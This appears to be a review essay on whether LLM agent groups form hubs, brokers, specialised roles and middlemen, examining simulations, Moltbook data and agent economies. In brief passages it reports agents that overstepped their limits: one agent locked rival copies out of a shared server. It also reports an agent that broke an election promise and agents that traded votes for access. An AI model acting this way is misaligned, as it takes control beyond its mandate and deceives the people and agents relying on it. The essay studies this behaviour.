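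To predict the outcome, the paper uses a mean-field model, which ignores individual agents and follows only the average behaviour of each type. Let θ be type R's share of all outgoing or incoming weight, and let Δ be its share of the weight added at the next step. Then

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{1}{t+1}\,(\Delta_{t+1} - \theta_t)$$

which is just a running average. The expected value of Δ depends on the current shares, because they affect who gets to pitch to whom. Call that expected value *F*(θ). If it is larger than θ, the share tends to rise, and if it is smaller, the share tends to fall. The process settles where θ = *F*(θ). Zhang and Krishnamurthy prove that there is only one such resting point as long as the feedback is weak enough.

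The theorem implies that if the two types were identical, the only resting point would be an even split, because nothing would favor either type. Any lead that one type gained through early luck would fade. The model therefore describes how differences between agents turn into differences in position, not how identical agents could spontaneously come to hold different positions. Every experiment in the paper also compares two unlike types.

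Zhang and Krishnamurthy estimated *F* by training a small model on the agents' actual decisions and averaging its predictions for each pairing of types. Across 50 cases, the predicted shares were off by an average of about 10% for GPT-4.1 with GPT-4.1-mini and about 11% for a pair of Gemini models. This is a decent fit for such a simple model, but it doesn't show which individual becomes a hub.

### Strong models and persuasive roles

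Within the GPT, Gemini and Llama families, the stronger model, which was larger or newer, usually had more influence than the weaker one. Proprietary models also generally had more influence than open ones in three mixed pairings, such as GPT with Llama.

The prompt makes it doubtful that these results show agents can recognise a better colleague. Receivers see the name of the sender's model, and their instructions tell them to decide according to which agent they judge more reliable. An agent could favour GPT-4.1 over GPT-4.1-mini because of the suffix. Running the same experiment with the names hidden or swapped would show whether receivers were responding to the pitch or the name.

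An agent's role affected its influence more than its model did. When all agents ran on Gemini-3.5-Flash, Explainers gained more influence than Verifiers, Proponents more than Opponents, and Comprehensive Analysts more than Selective ones. The first role in each pair generally stayed ahead even when the second ran on a stronger Gemini model, which Zhang and Krishnamurthy call a glass-ceiling effect. A likely reason is that an agent told to explain writes a more inviting pitch than one told to check.

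No prompt told the Explainers to become central, so their position is emergent in a weak sense. But the designers gave the two groups different roles, and that difference determined which group led. By a strict standard, the Explainers' position is closer to a role that the prompt creates than to one that arises spontaneously among equals.

### How autonomous is the network?

The title of the paper speaks of "autonomous networks". The agents do decide how much to grant, but the administrator decides who meets whom, and it favours types that are already prominent. It draws a sender or a receiver of type R with probability

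$$\pi_R = \frac{W_R + 1.5\,N_R}{W + 1.5\,N}$$

Here *W* is the total weight in the network, summed over the three resources, and *N* is the number of agents. The subscript marks type R's part of each. The administrator uses outgoing weight to draw senders and incoming weight to draw receivers. After 100 steps, *W* is 300. If half of the 54 agents are then of type R but the type has 60% of the weight, the administrator will draw a type R agent 58% of the time.

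Zhang and Krishnamurthy acknowledge that visibility and the agents' decisions together shape the hierarchy. They defend the rule by arguing that real agents see only part of a network and that showing every agent to every other would take a lot of resources. This is reasonable, but a limited view does not have to favour prominent agents. The administrator could also show each agent a few others at random.

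The paper's default settings allow a rough estimate of the rule's effect. Suppose receivers accept every pitch but grant type R senders 50% more than type B senders. Type R would settle at about 55% of all outgoing weight if the administrator drew both types equally often, and at about 62% under the actual rule. If receivers treated both types alike, each would settle at 50% under either rule. In this example, the agents' preference creates the gap, and the rule more than doubles type R's lead over an even split, from 5 percentage points to 12.

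The case for preferential attachment between individuals is weaker. After the administrator draws a type, it picks an agent of that type at random, so popular agents are no more likely to appear than obscure ones within the type. The prompts also don't include how many connections anyone has, so agents can respond to a role, a model name or a good pitch, but not directly to popularity.

Individual hubs can still form simply because some agents arrive earlier than others. With the default settings, each of the four original agents is drawn as a receiver about 12 times on average over the whole run, while an agent that arrives at step 50 is drawn about three times. The paper notes that a few agents end up with many links and contrasts this with the standard random graph. All nodes in that graph are present from the start, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the agents' choices from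 the effect of arriving early. A better null model would be the same protocol with the agents' replies replaced by random numbers.

### What prominent agents do to the answers

Zhang and Krishnamurthy then froze the finished networks and let the agents exchange information for five more rounds, on 50 questions. In each round, they counted how many agents answered correctly and how many hallucinated, meaning they made claims with no basis in the evidence. Correct answers became more common over the rounds and hallucinations less common when the prominent agents were reliable, but both trends reversed when those agents were unreliable. False claims that started with central agents reached more of the network than those that started at the edge, which often didn't spread.

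The paper plots these changes but doesn't give their values, so their direction is clearer than their size. All agents in this test ran on the same Gemini model, so the differences in reliability cannot come from the model and presumably come from the agents' roles. This makes it a test of persuasive but careless agents more than of weak ones.

The last experiment adjusted the hierarchy. When an agent of type B grants weight *w* to a sender of type R, the program subtracts a penalty β:

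$$w_\beta = \max(0,\; w - \beta)$$

A β of 0.2 reduces a grant of 0.7 to 0.5 and a grant of 0.1 to zero. As β rose, correct answers became modestly more common in networks led by the less reliable type and gradually less common in those led by the reliable type. The pattern was the same in debates, where Gemini-3.1-Pro scored the quality of the answers.

The abstract goes further and claims that reinforcing the hierarchy improves results when stronger agents are central. The formula doesn't test that, because β cannot be negative and so can only weaken the hierarchy. But weakening such a hierarchy does some harm, so a designer needs to know whether the central agents are the stronger ones before flattening a network.

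### Hubs on Moltbook

Moltbook is much larger than these simulations, and no researcher chose who could talk to whom there. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from its first 40 days, along with more than 120,000 agent profiles.

Attention on the platform is extremely unequal. The Gini coefficient, the usual measure of inequality, runs from 0, when every account has the same amount, to 1, when one account has everything. In the first twelve days, Price and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.601 for posts written and 0.992 for upvotes received. The top 1% of accounts received 97% of the upvotes, and the coefficient for upvotes was still 0.786 without those accounts. Over the longer period, Zerhoudi and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.935 for karma, the platform's reputation score.

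Upvotes are an unreliable guide to who talks to whom. One post received 886,840 upvotes, more than 50 times the number of accounts that Price and colleagues saw post or comment. Many of those votes probably came from repeated voting or from accounts that never posted or commented. The public data don't show who voted.

Reply networks are more informative, and they also contain hubs. In *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, Hou and Ji (2026) drew a link whenever one agent had replied to another, which gave 161,320 links among 17,417 agents by February 2. A tenth of the agents received nearly half of all interactions. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) describes a hub-and-spoke pattern in a network of 5,981 agents, where well-connected agents mostly exchanged replies with poorly connected ones.

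*Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) compares Moltbook with SocioPatterns, a collection of data on face-to-face contacts between people. The Gini coefficient for the number of connections was 0.78 on Moltbook and 0.37 in the face-to-face data. The comparison puts Moltbook at a disadvantage because a person in a room can talk to only a few others at a time, while a forum post can draw hundreds of replies. The paper attributes the result to the design of the interactions, not to the agents' cognitive limits.

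The hubs rarely hold conversations. Reciprocity on Moltbook, the share of links that run in both directions, is 1% according to Price and colleagues, 3.3% according to Zerhoudi and colleagues, and 19.7% according to *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*. Different definitions explain at least part of the spread. Price and colleagues could see only comments made directly on a post, up to 100 per post, so they missed many possible answers. Still, all three figures are below the 22% to 60% that Zerhoudi and colleagues cite for human platforms. They also found that 91% of authors never returned to their own threads and that in 86% of conversations no reply received a reply.

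Price and colleagues ranked agents separately for commenting on many others' posts and for attracting comments from active commenters. No agent was in the top 20 on both lists. An agent that only broadcasts, or only receives, cannot pass messages along within that network. At least one agent was a partial exception. It had the highest PageRank, a score that counts comments from prominent agents more heavily, and it received comments from 423 agents and wrote to 401.

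### Bridges between communities

Price and colleagues also looked for agents that connect communities. The highest betweenness score among the agents was twice the second-highest and more than five times the third. They take this to suggest that the top two agents mediate the flow of information between communities. But they calculated these scores from the network of shared boards, where two agents can be linked without any contact.

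Comments are more direct evidence. Of the agents that commented, 63% did so on only one board, while one agent commented on 250. Price and colleagues place such agents in structural holes, the gaps between groups that are otherwise unconnected. But that agent's activity was also among the most concentrated in time, which fits bulk commenting at least as well as brokerage.

Moltbook may not have needed brokers to connect its communities. When Price and colleagues divided the comment network into communities, about 70% of links crossed between them. A broker between two groups adds little if most of their members' links already lead outside their own group.

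Hou and Ji provide a more formal test, although they did not design it as one. They compared Moltbook with a null model that shuffles who is linked to whom but keeps each agent's number of incoming and outgoing links, and counted the patterns of links among groups of three agents. One pattern is the open chain, in which B stands between A and C as a broker would. In a sample of 5,000 agents, open chains were rarer than in the shuffled networks, as were nearly all patterns with any links. Moltbook therefore had fewer places for a broker than expected by chance, given how many links its agents had. This comparison can't show whether the hubs are surprising, because the null model keeps them in place.

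Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, sorted 90,704 Moltbook agents into clusters by five measures of network position, including betweenness. The largest cluster, a barely active periphery, contained 93.5% of the agents. They labelled 1,322 agents "specialized connectors", 66 "high-centrality hubs" and 11 "super-connectors". These labels are only interpretations of combinations of scores, and Yee and Koh warn that the clusters look so distinct partly because the periphery is so large and uniform.

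### What else could have made the hubs

Human owners are the most obvious alternative explanation for hubs on Moltbook. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), anyone with an API key, the password that lets a program use the site, could post in the name of any registered agent. It also reports that several of the most widely shared screenshots were traced to human marketing accounts or showed posts that never existed. Even when an agent writes its own posts, a person has usually configured it. Hou and Ji therefore call Moltbook a "hybrid human–AI system". An account may be prominent because its agent is persuasive or because its owner promotes it well.

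Researchers also do not know which language models the agents use, since Yee and Koh note that their data do not record this. If a few hubs ran on much stronger models than the other agents, they would resemble the stronger agents in Zhang and Krishnamurthy's experiments, and we could learn little from their rise about whether hubs form among equally capable agents.

The platform strongly influences how agents behave. Zerhoudi and colleagues explain that an agent typically downloads a checklist from Moltbook every 30 minutes and follows it, looking at the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. A redesign of the checklist after March 1 halved the number of daily posts, and general encouragement to upvote good posts had no effect until upvoting became a step on the list. If thousands of agents open the same feed and it puts popular posts first, hubs will form even if the agents have no preference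 for popularity. Showing some agents a feed in random order would be a simple way to test whether the ranking produces the hubs.

Most links are also very weak evidence of a relationship. In Hou and Ji's network, only about one in 1,900 possible links exists, and a single reply is enough to create one. A stray comment can therefore directly link two distant parts of the network and give its author a high betweenness score. Almost half of the accounts in the data of Price and colleagues posted or commented exactly once. Most were active for less than an hour, and Zerhoudi and colleagues add that the agents keep no memory between sessions. Few agents could therefore have learned to rely on a particular go-between.

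The hubs on Moltbook are real despite these problems. Attention there is highly concentrated by every measure researchers have tried, and starting with the prominent accounts is a sensible way to reach many agents. But the problems make Moltbook poor evidence that language models create hubs on their own.

Agents have also organised outside such platforms. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) documents how OpenAI agents coordinated through a shared message board during a security incident in 2026. Their use of a shared board is not in itself evidence that any of them acted as a hub or broker.

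### Which findings are about brokers?

Most of this evidence concerns hubs. Models choosing from a list prefer well-connected partners, and upvotes and replies on Moltbook show where attention goes. Zhang and Krishnamurthy's influence scores come closest to measuring broadcasters, because they are higher for agents that send more than they receive.

There is much less evidence on brokers. It consists of the betweenness scores and wide-ranging commenters in Price and colleagues' data, Yee and Koh's "connectors", and two findings that count against brokers. Models tend to link friends of friends, and Moltbook has a shortage of open chains. All of this evidence concerns positions a broker could occupy. None of these studies followed a piece of information from one agent through a second to a third, or checked whether the third could have got it another way.

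## Do similar agents settle into different roles?

A broker relays offers while other agents produce and buy, so none will emerge in a market where all the agents run on the same model and make the same choices. This problem mostly didn't arise in the experiments on hubs, because their agents already differed in model, assigned role or time of arrival. Other researchers have tested whether similar agents divide the labour when they work together, and their results conflict.

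### Copies that make the same choice

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with groups of Claude agents. In one, 30 agents on the same model started building a computer game at the same time. Each could choose any name for its own branch of the shared code, and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". In a writers' workshop where agents were given no subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When each member of a swarm had to create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which renders images, or a compiler that can compile itself, even though they could have told each other their plans.

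These agents were choosing names and projects, not roles, but the same tendency to act alike also affects how agents share resources. In one case, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic explains that agents differ only in their context, surrounding software and underlying model, so agents that share all three tend to act alike. Such agents might all try to become middlemen at once.

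In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a team of agents has no assigned roles. They gave mathematics problems to teams of three agents, all running the same model. In the ordinary version, a Planner broke the problem down, an Executor worked it out and a Reviewer checked the answer. In the role-free version, all three agents were told in the same prompt that they were solving the problem together and should continue the work. They still took turns in a fixed order, read what the others had written and knew their place in the order.

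The researchers counted how often all three agents gave a final answer of their own in the first cycle of turns. They ran the role-free version both with and without feedback from an outside evaluator.

| Model | With roles | Without roles or feedback | Without roles, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31B | 0% | 98% | 97% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12% | 85% | 88% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 87% | 90% |

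Most of the change came from the Planner, whose role prompt had forbidden it to give an answer. Without that prompt, the first agent usually solved the whole problem. In the gemma-4 and Llama teams, the second agent then mostly repeated the first agent's calculations.

The percentages partly reflect the wording of the role-free prompt, which also asked each agent for its current best answer. Yang and colleagues therefore base their claim on the size of the change. They also had another language model judge a sample of first cycles. It found no division of labour in 86% to 100% of the role-free cycles, depending on the agents' model, and some division in every cycle with roles. However, it may have guessed which prompts the agents had received.

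Removing the roles did not make the teams' first answers less accurate. This may explain why the agents didn't divide the work, because an agent that can solve the whole problem gains little by leaving part of it to a copy of itself.

### Choosing roles in turn

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* reports that agents readily take on different roles if they can choose them one after another. It reports 25,000 task runs, though its table of experiments adds up to 20,810 tasks. Groups of 4 to 256 agents worked on tasks such as reviewing the security of a software interface or planning a company's move to a new security system. The agents in each group shared a mission and were scored as a group.

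A pilot study with eight GPT-4.1-mini agents compared four ways of assigning roles. A language model scored the results on a scale from 0.25 to 1.

| Protocol | How agents get their roles | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One appointed agent assigns them | 0.640 |
| Sequential | Each agent chooses after reading the finished work of those before it | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | All announce their intentions, then all decide | 0.510 |
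| Shared | All choose at once, knowing only who did what on earlier tasks | 0.503 |

The paper attributes the poor result of the shared protocol to agents that duplicated each other's roles. Simple arithmetic shows why copies find this hard to avoid. Suppose eight agents face eight different jobs and each picks one at random. On average, they will cover only

$$8\left(1-\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{8}\right)\approx 5.25$$

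of the eight jobs. If they all have the same favourite, as most of the agents naming their branches did, they will do one job eight times. But if they choose in turn and avoid the jobs already taken, they will cover all eight, even if they are exact copies. The order of turns is enough to break the symmetry.

The agents' roles did not last. Groups of eight agents invented 5,006 different role names over the experiment, and an index of role stability fell to nearly zero. In one example, 16 agents came up with 115 roles in ten tasks. A new name is poor evidence of new behaviour, since a "compliance architect" and a "regulatory design lead" could write the same memo. Agents' decisions to sit out a task are better evidence that they behave differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to sit out 8.6% of the time, and in groups of 256 agents about 45% were idle. An agent that sits out because others have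 covered the work is behaving differently from them, but this may be only because of its place in the queue.

Yang and colleagues' agents also worked in a fixed order and read each other's output, yet they repeated each other's work. The instructions probably account for much of the difference. Agents in the sequential protocol are invited to choose a role or abstain, whereas agents given the role-free prompt are all asked for an answer. Turn order lets identical agents divide the work, but it may not be enough to make them do so.

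Roles did persist in another part of *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, where agents built up skill profiles and a program matched them to subtasks by competence. The stability index was 0.750 with four agents and 0.906 with 64. The paper gives nearly the same numbers, 75% and 91%, as the share of unique roles at those group sizes, which leaves some doubt about what the figures measure. The matching program also partly determined the roles.

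### Building up a history

If agents get better at whatever they do most, a small early difference can become a lasting one. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) built this kind of learning into a simulated village of 18 agents. They ran it for 30 rounds to test a theory of Chinese rural society. The agents discussed how to divide the labour, and each decided how to split its time among three goods. Each community pooled its output and shared it according to its members' tastes.

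In the condition with equal skills, every agent started with a skill of 2 in each good. The agents were not interchangeable, though. Twelve belonged to one of two families and six had no family, and all of them had random tastes and moral leanings. An agent's output of a good in one round is

$$y=\ell\,\log(1+s)$$

where ℓ is the share of its labour that goes to that good and *s* is its skill. After each round, the skill rises by ℓ. An agent that makes only one good has a skill of 12 after ten rounds and produces 2.56 units in the next. An agent that divides its time equally has a skill of 5.33 in each good and produces 1.85 units in total. The longer an agent specialises, the more it would lose by switching to another good.

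Ji and colleagues report that a "lock-in" score reached 0.972 when the groups started with equal skills and 0.985 when they started with different ones. The score is a cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of numbers have the same proportions. One appendix defines it as the similarity between an agent's tastes and its skills, and another as that between its labour and its skills. Ji and colleagues treat the high scores as evidence of a stable division of labour, but neither version measures that, because neither compares an agent with any other agent.

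Suppose an agent wants the three goods in the proportions 50:30:20 and always divides its labour in those proportions. After 30 rounds, its skills are 17, 11 and 8, and its score on the first definition is 0.998. Yet it is making the mix it wants to consume, which is closer to self-sufficiency than to a division of labour. On the second definition, 18 agents that all divided their time equally would score a perfect 1. The score of 0.972 is therefore evidence that agents settled into steady habits, but not that their habits differed. Removing the modules for emotion, ethics and social identity left the score just as high, at 0.979, and the researchers conclude that this stability comes largely from the language model itself.

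The six agents in *OpenLife* had much richer histories. Over about twelve weeks, each built up its own memory and rewrote the files that described its character and policies. Each paid for its activity from a limited budget, at first a fixed $600 and later an allowance of $15 a day. The researchers measured how distinct the agents were by turning their texts into points in a mathematical space and calculating a silhouette score for each text:

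$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

Here *a* is the average distance to the same agent's other texts, and *b* is the average distance to the texts of the most similar other agent. A score near zero means you can't tell from a text which agent wrote it.

For texts agents produced on their own initiative, the average score rose from near zero in early April to a peak in mid-May, then stayed well above its starting level. Their work also differed visibly. For example, the agent sami wrote essays and sold a book of them for $5, while uro composed more than a thousand pieces of music. But the score for their Discord conversations stayed near zero throughout, because the agents drifted towards a shared style. The score measures the content of texts, so it would not show differences in who passes messages to whom.

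The agents ran on four model families, which could explain some of the differences, as it probably did in El Kandoussi's mixed-model groups. The most useful comparison is therefore between sami and uro, which both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but still took up different work. Their separate memories are a plausible cause, but sami also started earlier, and two agents are too few to be sure.

### Letting a market select

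In *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), a market decides which agents survive, so no agent has to choose a speciality. The agents all share one frozen model and differ in their prompts, which specify when they wake up and what they do. At each step, the highest bidder among the awake agents acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, or to the house if it is the first, and collects any reward its action earns.

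Suppose a planner wins with a bid of 2, an executor then wins with 3, and a verifier then wins with 4 and completes the task for a reward of 10. The planner pays 2 and receives 3, the executor pays 3 and receives 4, and the verifier pays 4 and receives 10, so all three gain. If the task fails, the planner and the executor still gain 1 each, but the verifier loses 4. Over many tasks, an agent profits if it leaves the work in a state that others will pay to continue.

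Agents also pay rent, and those whose wealth falls below zero disappear. Each new agent receives either an altered copy of a rich agent's prompt or a corrected copy of a failed agent's. The first time a new agent can act, it bids slightly more than its strongest rival, so it is guaranteed at least one turn.

However, the specialists emerged from agents that already differed. In four of the five tasks, the researchers started with role prompts such as planner, executor and verifier. In the fifth, on financial research, they gave each agent access to only one of four tools. The market could then refine, multiply or eliminate these initial roles.

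When Qi and colleagues added a generalist with all four financial tools, its line grew briefly and then shrank back to a single agent, while two specialist lines grew to between five and eight agents each. The researchers suggest that the specialists developed sharper rules for narrow problems, while the generalist collected broad, rather diluted instructions.

Selection can also merge roles. In the scientific research task, descendants of one executor accounted for nine of the eleven successful episodes. Their prompts gradually came to include checks that had previously required a verifier or a literature specialist, so the group needed fewer separate roles.

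### What could reconcile the results?

Anthropic found that agents given the same prompt can specialise as well as behave alike. It asked 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, and gave them a virtual machine each and a shared forum. It says the agents built their own tools and learned to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. The swarm running on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws. Agents working independently in assigned parts of the code found 21, only 12 of which the swarm also found. But the two groups searched different areas and used different amounts of computing, and Anthropic gives no measure of how far the agents specialised or how long they kept their specialities.

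Copies of an agent settle into lasting, different roles only if something makes them differ and something preserves the difference. The experiments varied widely in how far they met these conditions.

| Experiment | Starting differences | Memory | Incentive | Evidence of a role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, without roles | Place in the order | Shared history of one problem | Solve the problem | Who gives a final answer |
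| *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, sequential | Place in the order | Earlier agents' work on the task | Group result | Role names, abstentions |
| Ji and colleagues, equal skills | Family, tastes, moral leanings | Skills and trust over 30 rounds | Consumption from a shared pool | Similarity of tastes or labour to skills |
| *OpenLife* | Model, starting date | Personal memory over weeks | Limited budget | Distinctness of texts |
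| Qi and colleagues | Role prompts or tools | Inherited prompts and wealth | Payments, rent, bankruptcy | Growth of specialist lines |
| Anthropic, 45 agents | None in the prompt | Shared forum | Find new flaws | Researchers' description |

The 30 agents that named their branches started at the same moment with almost the same context, so there was little to make them differ. The sequential protocol made agents differ within each task but gave them no reason to keep the same role in the next. Learning by doing, personal memory and inherited prompts can all preserve differences between agents, which fits the more lasting patterns in the village, *OpenLife* and the market.

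The agents in the security swarm probably had another reason to do different work. A separate agent, which the researchers called the arbiter, accepted a flaw only if it was valid and nobody had reported it before, so agents got no credit for duplicating a finding. The agents that had to create something impressive could also communicate, but they had no such rule, and more than half chose one of the same two projects. Communication alone may not be enough to make agents differ if they lose nothing by doing the same as everyone else. A swarm whose arbiter also accepted repeated findings would test this explanation.

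Feedback is most likely to lead agents into different roles when each agent receives its own. Yang and colleagues found that the gemma-4 teams without roles or feedback kept to a single answer on 85% of the problems they first got wrong. With feedback, the teams tried new answers. But all three agents in a team received the same verdict and hint, so feedback could change the team's answer without giving its members different roles. In the market, by contrast, each agent had its own gains and losses.

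### Specialists and coordinators

A task specialist does one kind of work. A coordinator assigns other agents' tasks, passes on their results or controls their access to something they need, so they must work through it. None of these six studies found a coordinator that had emerged on its own, and where one existed, the researchers had appointed it.

The claim by Ji and colleagues that lasting authority emerged in their village comes closest. They score an agent's authority by how closely the labour plans it proposes to others match what those others do. An agent that proposes nothing to others scores zero by definition, so unsurprisingly the number of proposals predicted authority best. A close match also need not mean obedience, because agents on the same model may simply arrive at the same plan, just as 18 of 30 arrived at the same branch name. Every agent could send proposals directly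 to members of its community and decided on its own labour, so nobody had to go through the agents with high authority.

The village had a gap between its two families that a broker could have filled. Only 6.9% of proposals went from one family to the other, while 34.3% went between the families and the six agents who belonged to neither. One of those six could have carried plans between the families. The study counted proposals and measured how closely other agents matched them, but it did not measure whether anyone passed anything on.

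*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* also reports spontaneous hierarchy, measured by the longest chain of agents that depend on one another. The chain's average depth rose from 1.22 on the simplest tasks to 1.56 on the hardest. But a deeper chain need not mean more hierarchy, because an agent can build on another's work without taking orders from it. When the researchers removed the "hub" agent from a group of 32, quality recovered within one round. Every agent in that group was linked to every other, so none could have been the only route between two others. In a separate test with 16 agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6, groups with an appointed coordinator scored 0.767, while groups whose agents chose roles in turn scored 0.875, so such groups have little reason to create a coordinator.

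In Qi and colleagues' market, every active agent resembles a middleman because it buys an unfinished task from the previous agent and collects a payment from the next one. The payment rule gives this position to whichever agent wins the auction. No agent directs the others, and the generalist that might have made them unnecessary did not take over.

In one version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, the prompt named one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. Another version told agents which kinds of team to form, and a third let them decide. Anthropic concludes that the prompts made little difference, but it bases this on the finished games, which were bad in every version. The quality of the games doesn't show whether work passed through the chief executive. Across the three versions, agents on two of the newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, mostly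 kept to files they had written, which reduced conflicts and left less for a coordinator to do.

In a different experiment, some agents did control others' access. Anthropic asked three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. In many runs, one agent ended the resulting conflict by locking the others out of the server. That agent controlled access but did not coordinate the others, who were shut out and could not work through it. The outcome depended heavily on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce.

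Yang and colleagues tested how an agent uses a controlling position it already has. In every team, an answer normally reached the outside evaluator only if the third agent approved it. With a Reviewer's prompt, the gemma-4 agent in that position refused 75% of the time in later cycles where its instructions allowed approval. Without a role prompt, the third agent had the same power but refused only 4% of the time. The Reviewer's team eventually solved 22% of the problems it had first got wrong, compared with 61% for the role-free team. In a rerun on 400 problems, submitting every answer regardless of the Reviewer's decision raised this rate from 20% to 61%.

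## Do middlemen appear when agents trade?

A middleman is easier to detect in a market's records than a broker or a coordinator, because each resale appears as a purchase from one party and a later sale to another. Several research groups have built markets of LLM agents whose records could contain this pattern, but none reports an agent that earned its income mainly by reselling. However, most of these markets gave a middleman little to do, and the researchers were usually looking for something else. The absence of middlemen is informative only if the rules let an agent buy for resale or charge for an introduction, and if another party would have benefited from dealing with such an agent.

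### Economies with almost nothing to sell

The simplest of these economies has no goods. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) gave six identical agents 38 units of energy each. Every agent lost 3 units a day, plus 0.08 units for each call to its language model, and dropped out when its balance reached zero. An agent that did nothing would run out on the thirteenth day. To earn more, agents had to solve cybersecurity puzzles. Three appeared each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and an automatic checker verified the answers. Agents could also message each other, elect a leader and send each other energy, but no prompt told them to lend, bargain or cooperate. The researchers ran 24 such worlds for 25 days each, half with GPT models and half with DeepSeek models.

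In another world, which had no puzzles, the agents talked and voted but never sent each other any energy. Zhang and Shang conclude that communication, elections and a means of payment were not enough to produce exchange without productive work. A simpler explanation may be that the agents were not short of energy, since all six still had some left when they dropped out for using up a separate quota of model calls. The result also can't show whether middlemen appear, because this world had no goods to buy and no work to pass on.

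Once agents could earn energy, they shared some of it, making 86 transfers across the 12 worlds of the main comparison. The average transfer was 1.6 units, about half the daily charge. Thirty-four transfers went to agents with too little energy for the next daily charge, and 32 of those gave the recipient enough. Another 18 were loans that the borrower returned within a day. The agents had little surplus to trade, because the 12 worlds started with 2,736 units in total and earned only 944 more.

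The rules left some room for go-betweens. An agent could have borrowed from one neighbour to lend to another, as a bank does, or taken a fee for gathering votes. Zhang and Shang counted loans, rescues and promises between pairs of agents, and such counts can't show whether any agent did either.

In some worlds, the rules themselves created a powerful intermediary. In half of the main comparison, the elected leader decided who could work on the day's three puzzles, so it controlled access to the only source of income. In the other half, agents held the same elections but a program assigned the puzzles at random. Agents promised each other access to puzzles 10 times when the leader chose who worked on them, and never when the program did. One candidate offered another agent a puzzle in return for its support, won the election, gave all three puzzles to others and later admitted that it had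 broken its promise. In three cases, agents successfully traded a vote for a puzzle.

The leader's power also made the agents less equal. Zhang and Shang measured inequality by averaging the Gini coefficients for puzzles received and energy held. This average was 0.085 higher when the leader had real power (p = 0.025), and most of the difference came from energy.

The office was therefore assigned, but agents found their own ways to trade on it. They also partly settled who would hold it. The most frequent leader in each world held office on average 55% of the time when the office had power and 45% when it did not. An even rotation among six agents would give 17%. This could be symmetry breaking, but agents were alive for only 44% of the possible days, so later elections often had fewer candidates.

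GPT and DeepSeek agents also reacted differently when the researchers made losing energy harmless. Across four worlds, transfers fell from 41 to 1, almost entirely because GPT agents stopped making them. Promises of access became more common, but only among DeepSeek agents. A finding about what agents trade may therefore apply to one model family but not another.

### Barter among neighbours

Middlemen need goods to hold, which a barter market provides. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) set up a market with three goods and 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents. Six agents made good A, six made good B and six made good C. An agent lost 1 point for each unit it made and gained 3 points for each unit it consumed of either of the other two goods, but got nothing from consuming its own. Two agents that made different goods could therefore gain 2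 points each by making one unit apiece and swapping them. Each agent could trade and exchange private messages only with its seven to nine neighbours.

Agents had little reason to use middlemen, even though their links were restricted and the rules allowed an agent to pass goods between two others that could not reach each other. Every agent had at least three neighbours that made each good it needed, and any two agents with different specialities wanted each other's product, so neighbours could swap directly.

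Suppose agent K makes C, obtains a unit of A and offers it to a maker of B. The maker of B can already get A from at least three neighbours for one unit of B, so K can't ask for more. At that price, K gives up a unit of A worth 3 points for a unit of B worth 3 points. Agents apparently couldn't keep stock until prices changed either, because they consumed the goods they needed at the end of each round and had no action for holding them back.

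Ng and Shen did not measure resale. Finding none would not have shown whether LLM agents tend to become middlemen, because the design gave agents almost no reason to use one. A better test would give makers of A no neighbour that makes C and let all agents store what they buy. Makers of B could then profit by reselling C to makers of A.

Ng and Shen tested eight versions of the market, and in one of them agents could drop neighbours and request new ones. This was the only version where agents' own choices could have turned some of them into hubs. Honest agents earned 12% more in this version than in the one with communication alone. However, the paper reports only how much agents earned and how equally the earnings were spread, not which agents ended up with the most links.

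Another version did have a third party, called the mediator. At the start, agents proposed rules for it and voted on them. Then, for each trade, each side decided separately whether to use the mediator. If both chose to, the simulation's code, not an agent, applied the elected rule, and neither side could take the other's goods without delivering its own. The mediator was more like an escrow service than a broker because it owned nothing, charged nothing and handled only trades that the two sides had already proposed.

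Researchers compared a market with mediation to one with communication alone, gradually adding to each up to 16 saboteurs that accepted goods and delivered nothing. In the mediated market, agents handed 57.8% of their trades to a mediator. Honest agents there earned an average of 1,556 points over 200 rounds, compared with 1,209 in the other market, despite a third fewer trades overall (8,330 against 12,563). The researchers ran each version only once, but the results suggest that the number of trades is a poor guide to how much good a market does.

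These figures also give a rough idea of what an agent could have charged for the same service. Each of the 18 honest agents gained 347 points, and the mediator handled about 4,800 trades:

$$\frac{18\times(1556-1209)}{0.578\times 8330}\approx 1.3$$

Each mediated trade gained about 1.3 points, out of the 4 points that a one-for-one swap creates. Agents might therefore have paid for a trustworthy go-between, but none could sell the service while the mediator offered it for free. An experimenter could remove the free mediator and let agents offer their own guarantees for a fee.

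### A coffee market where anyone may resell

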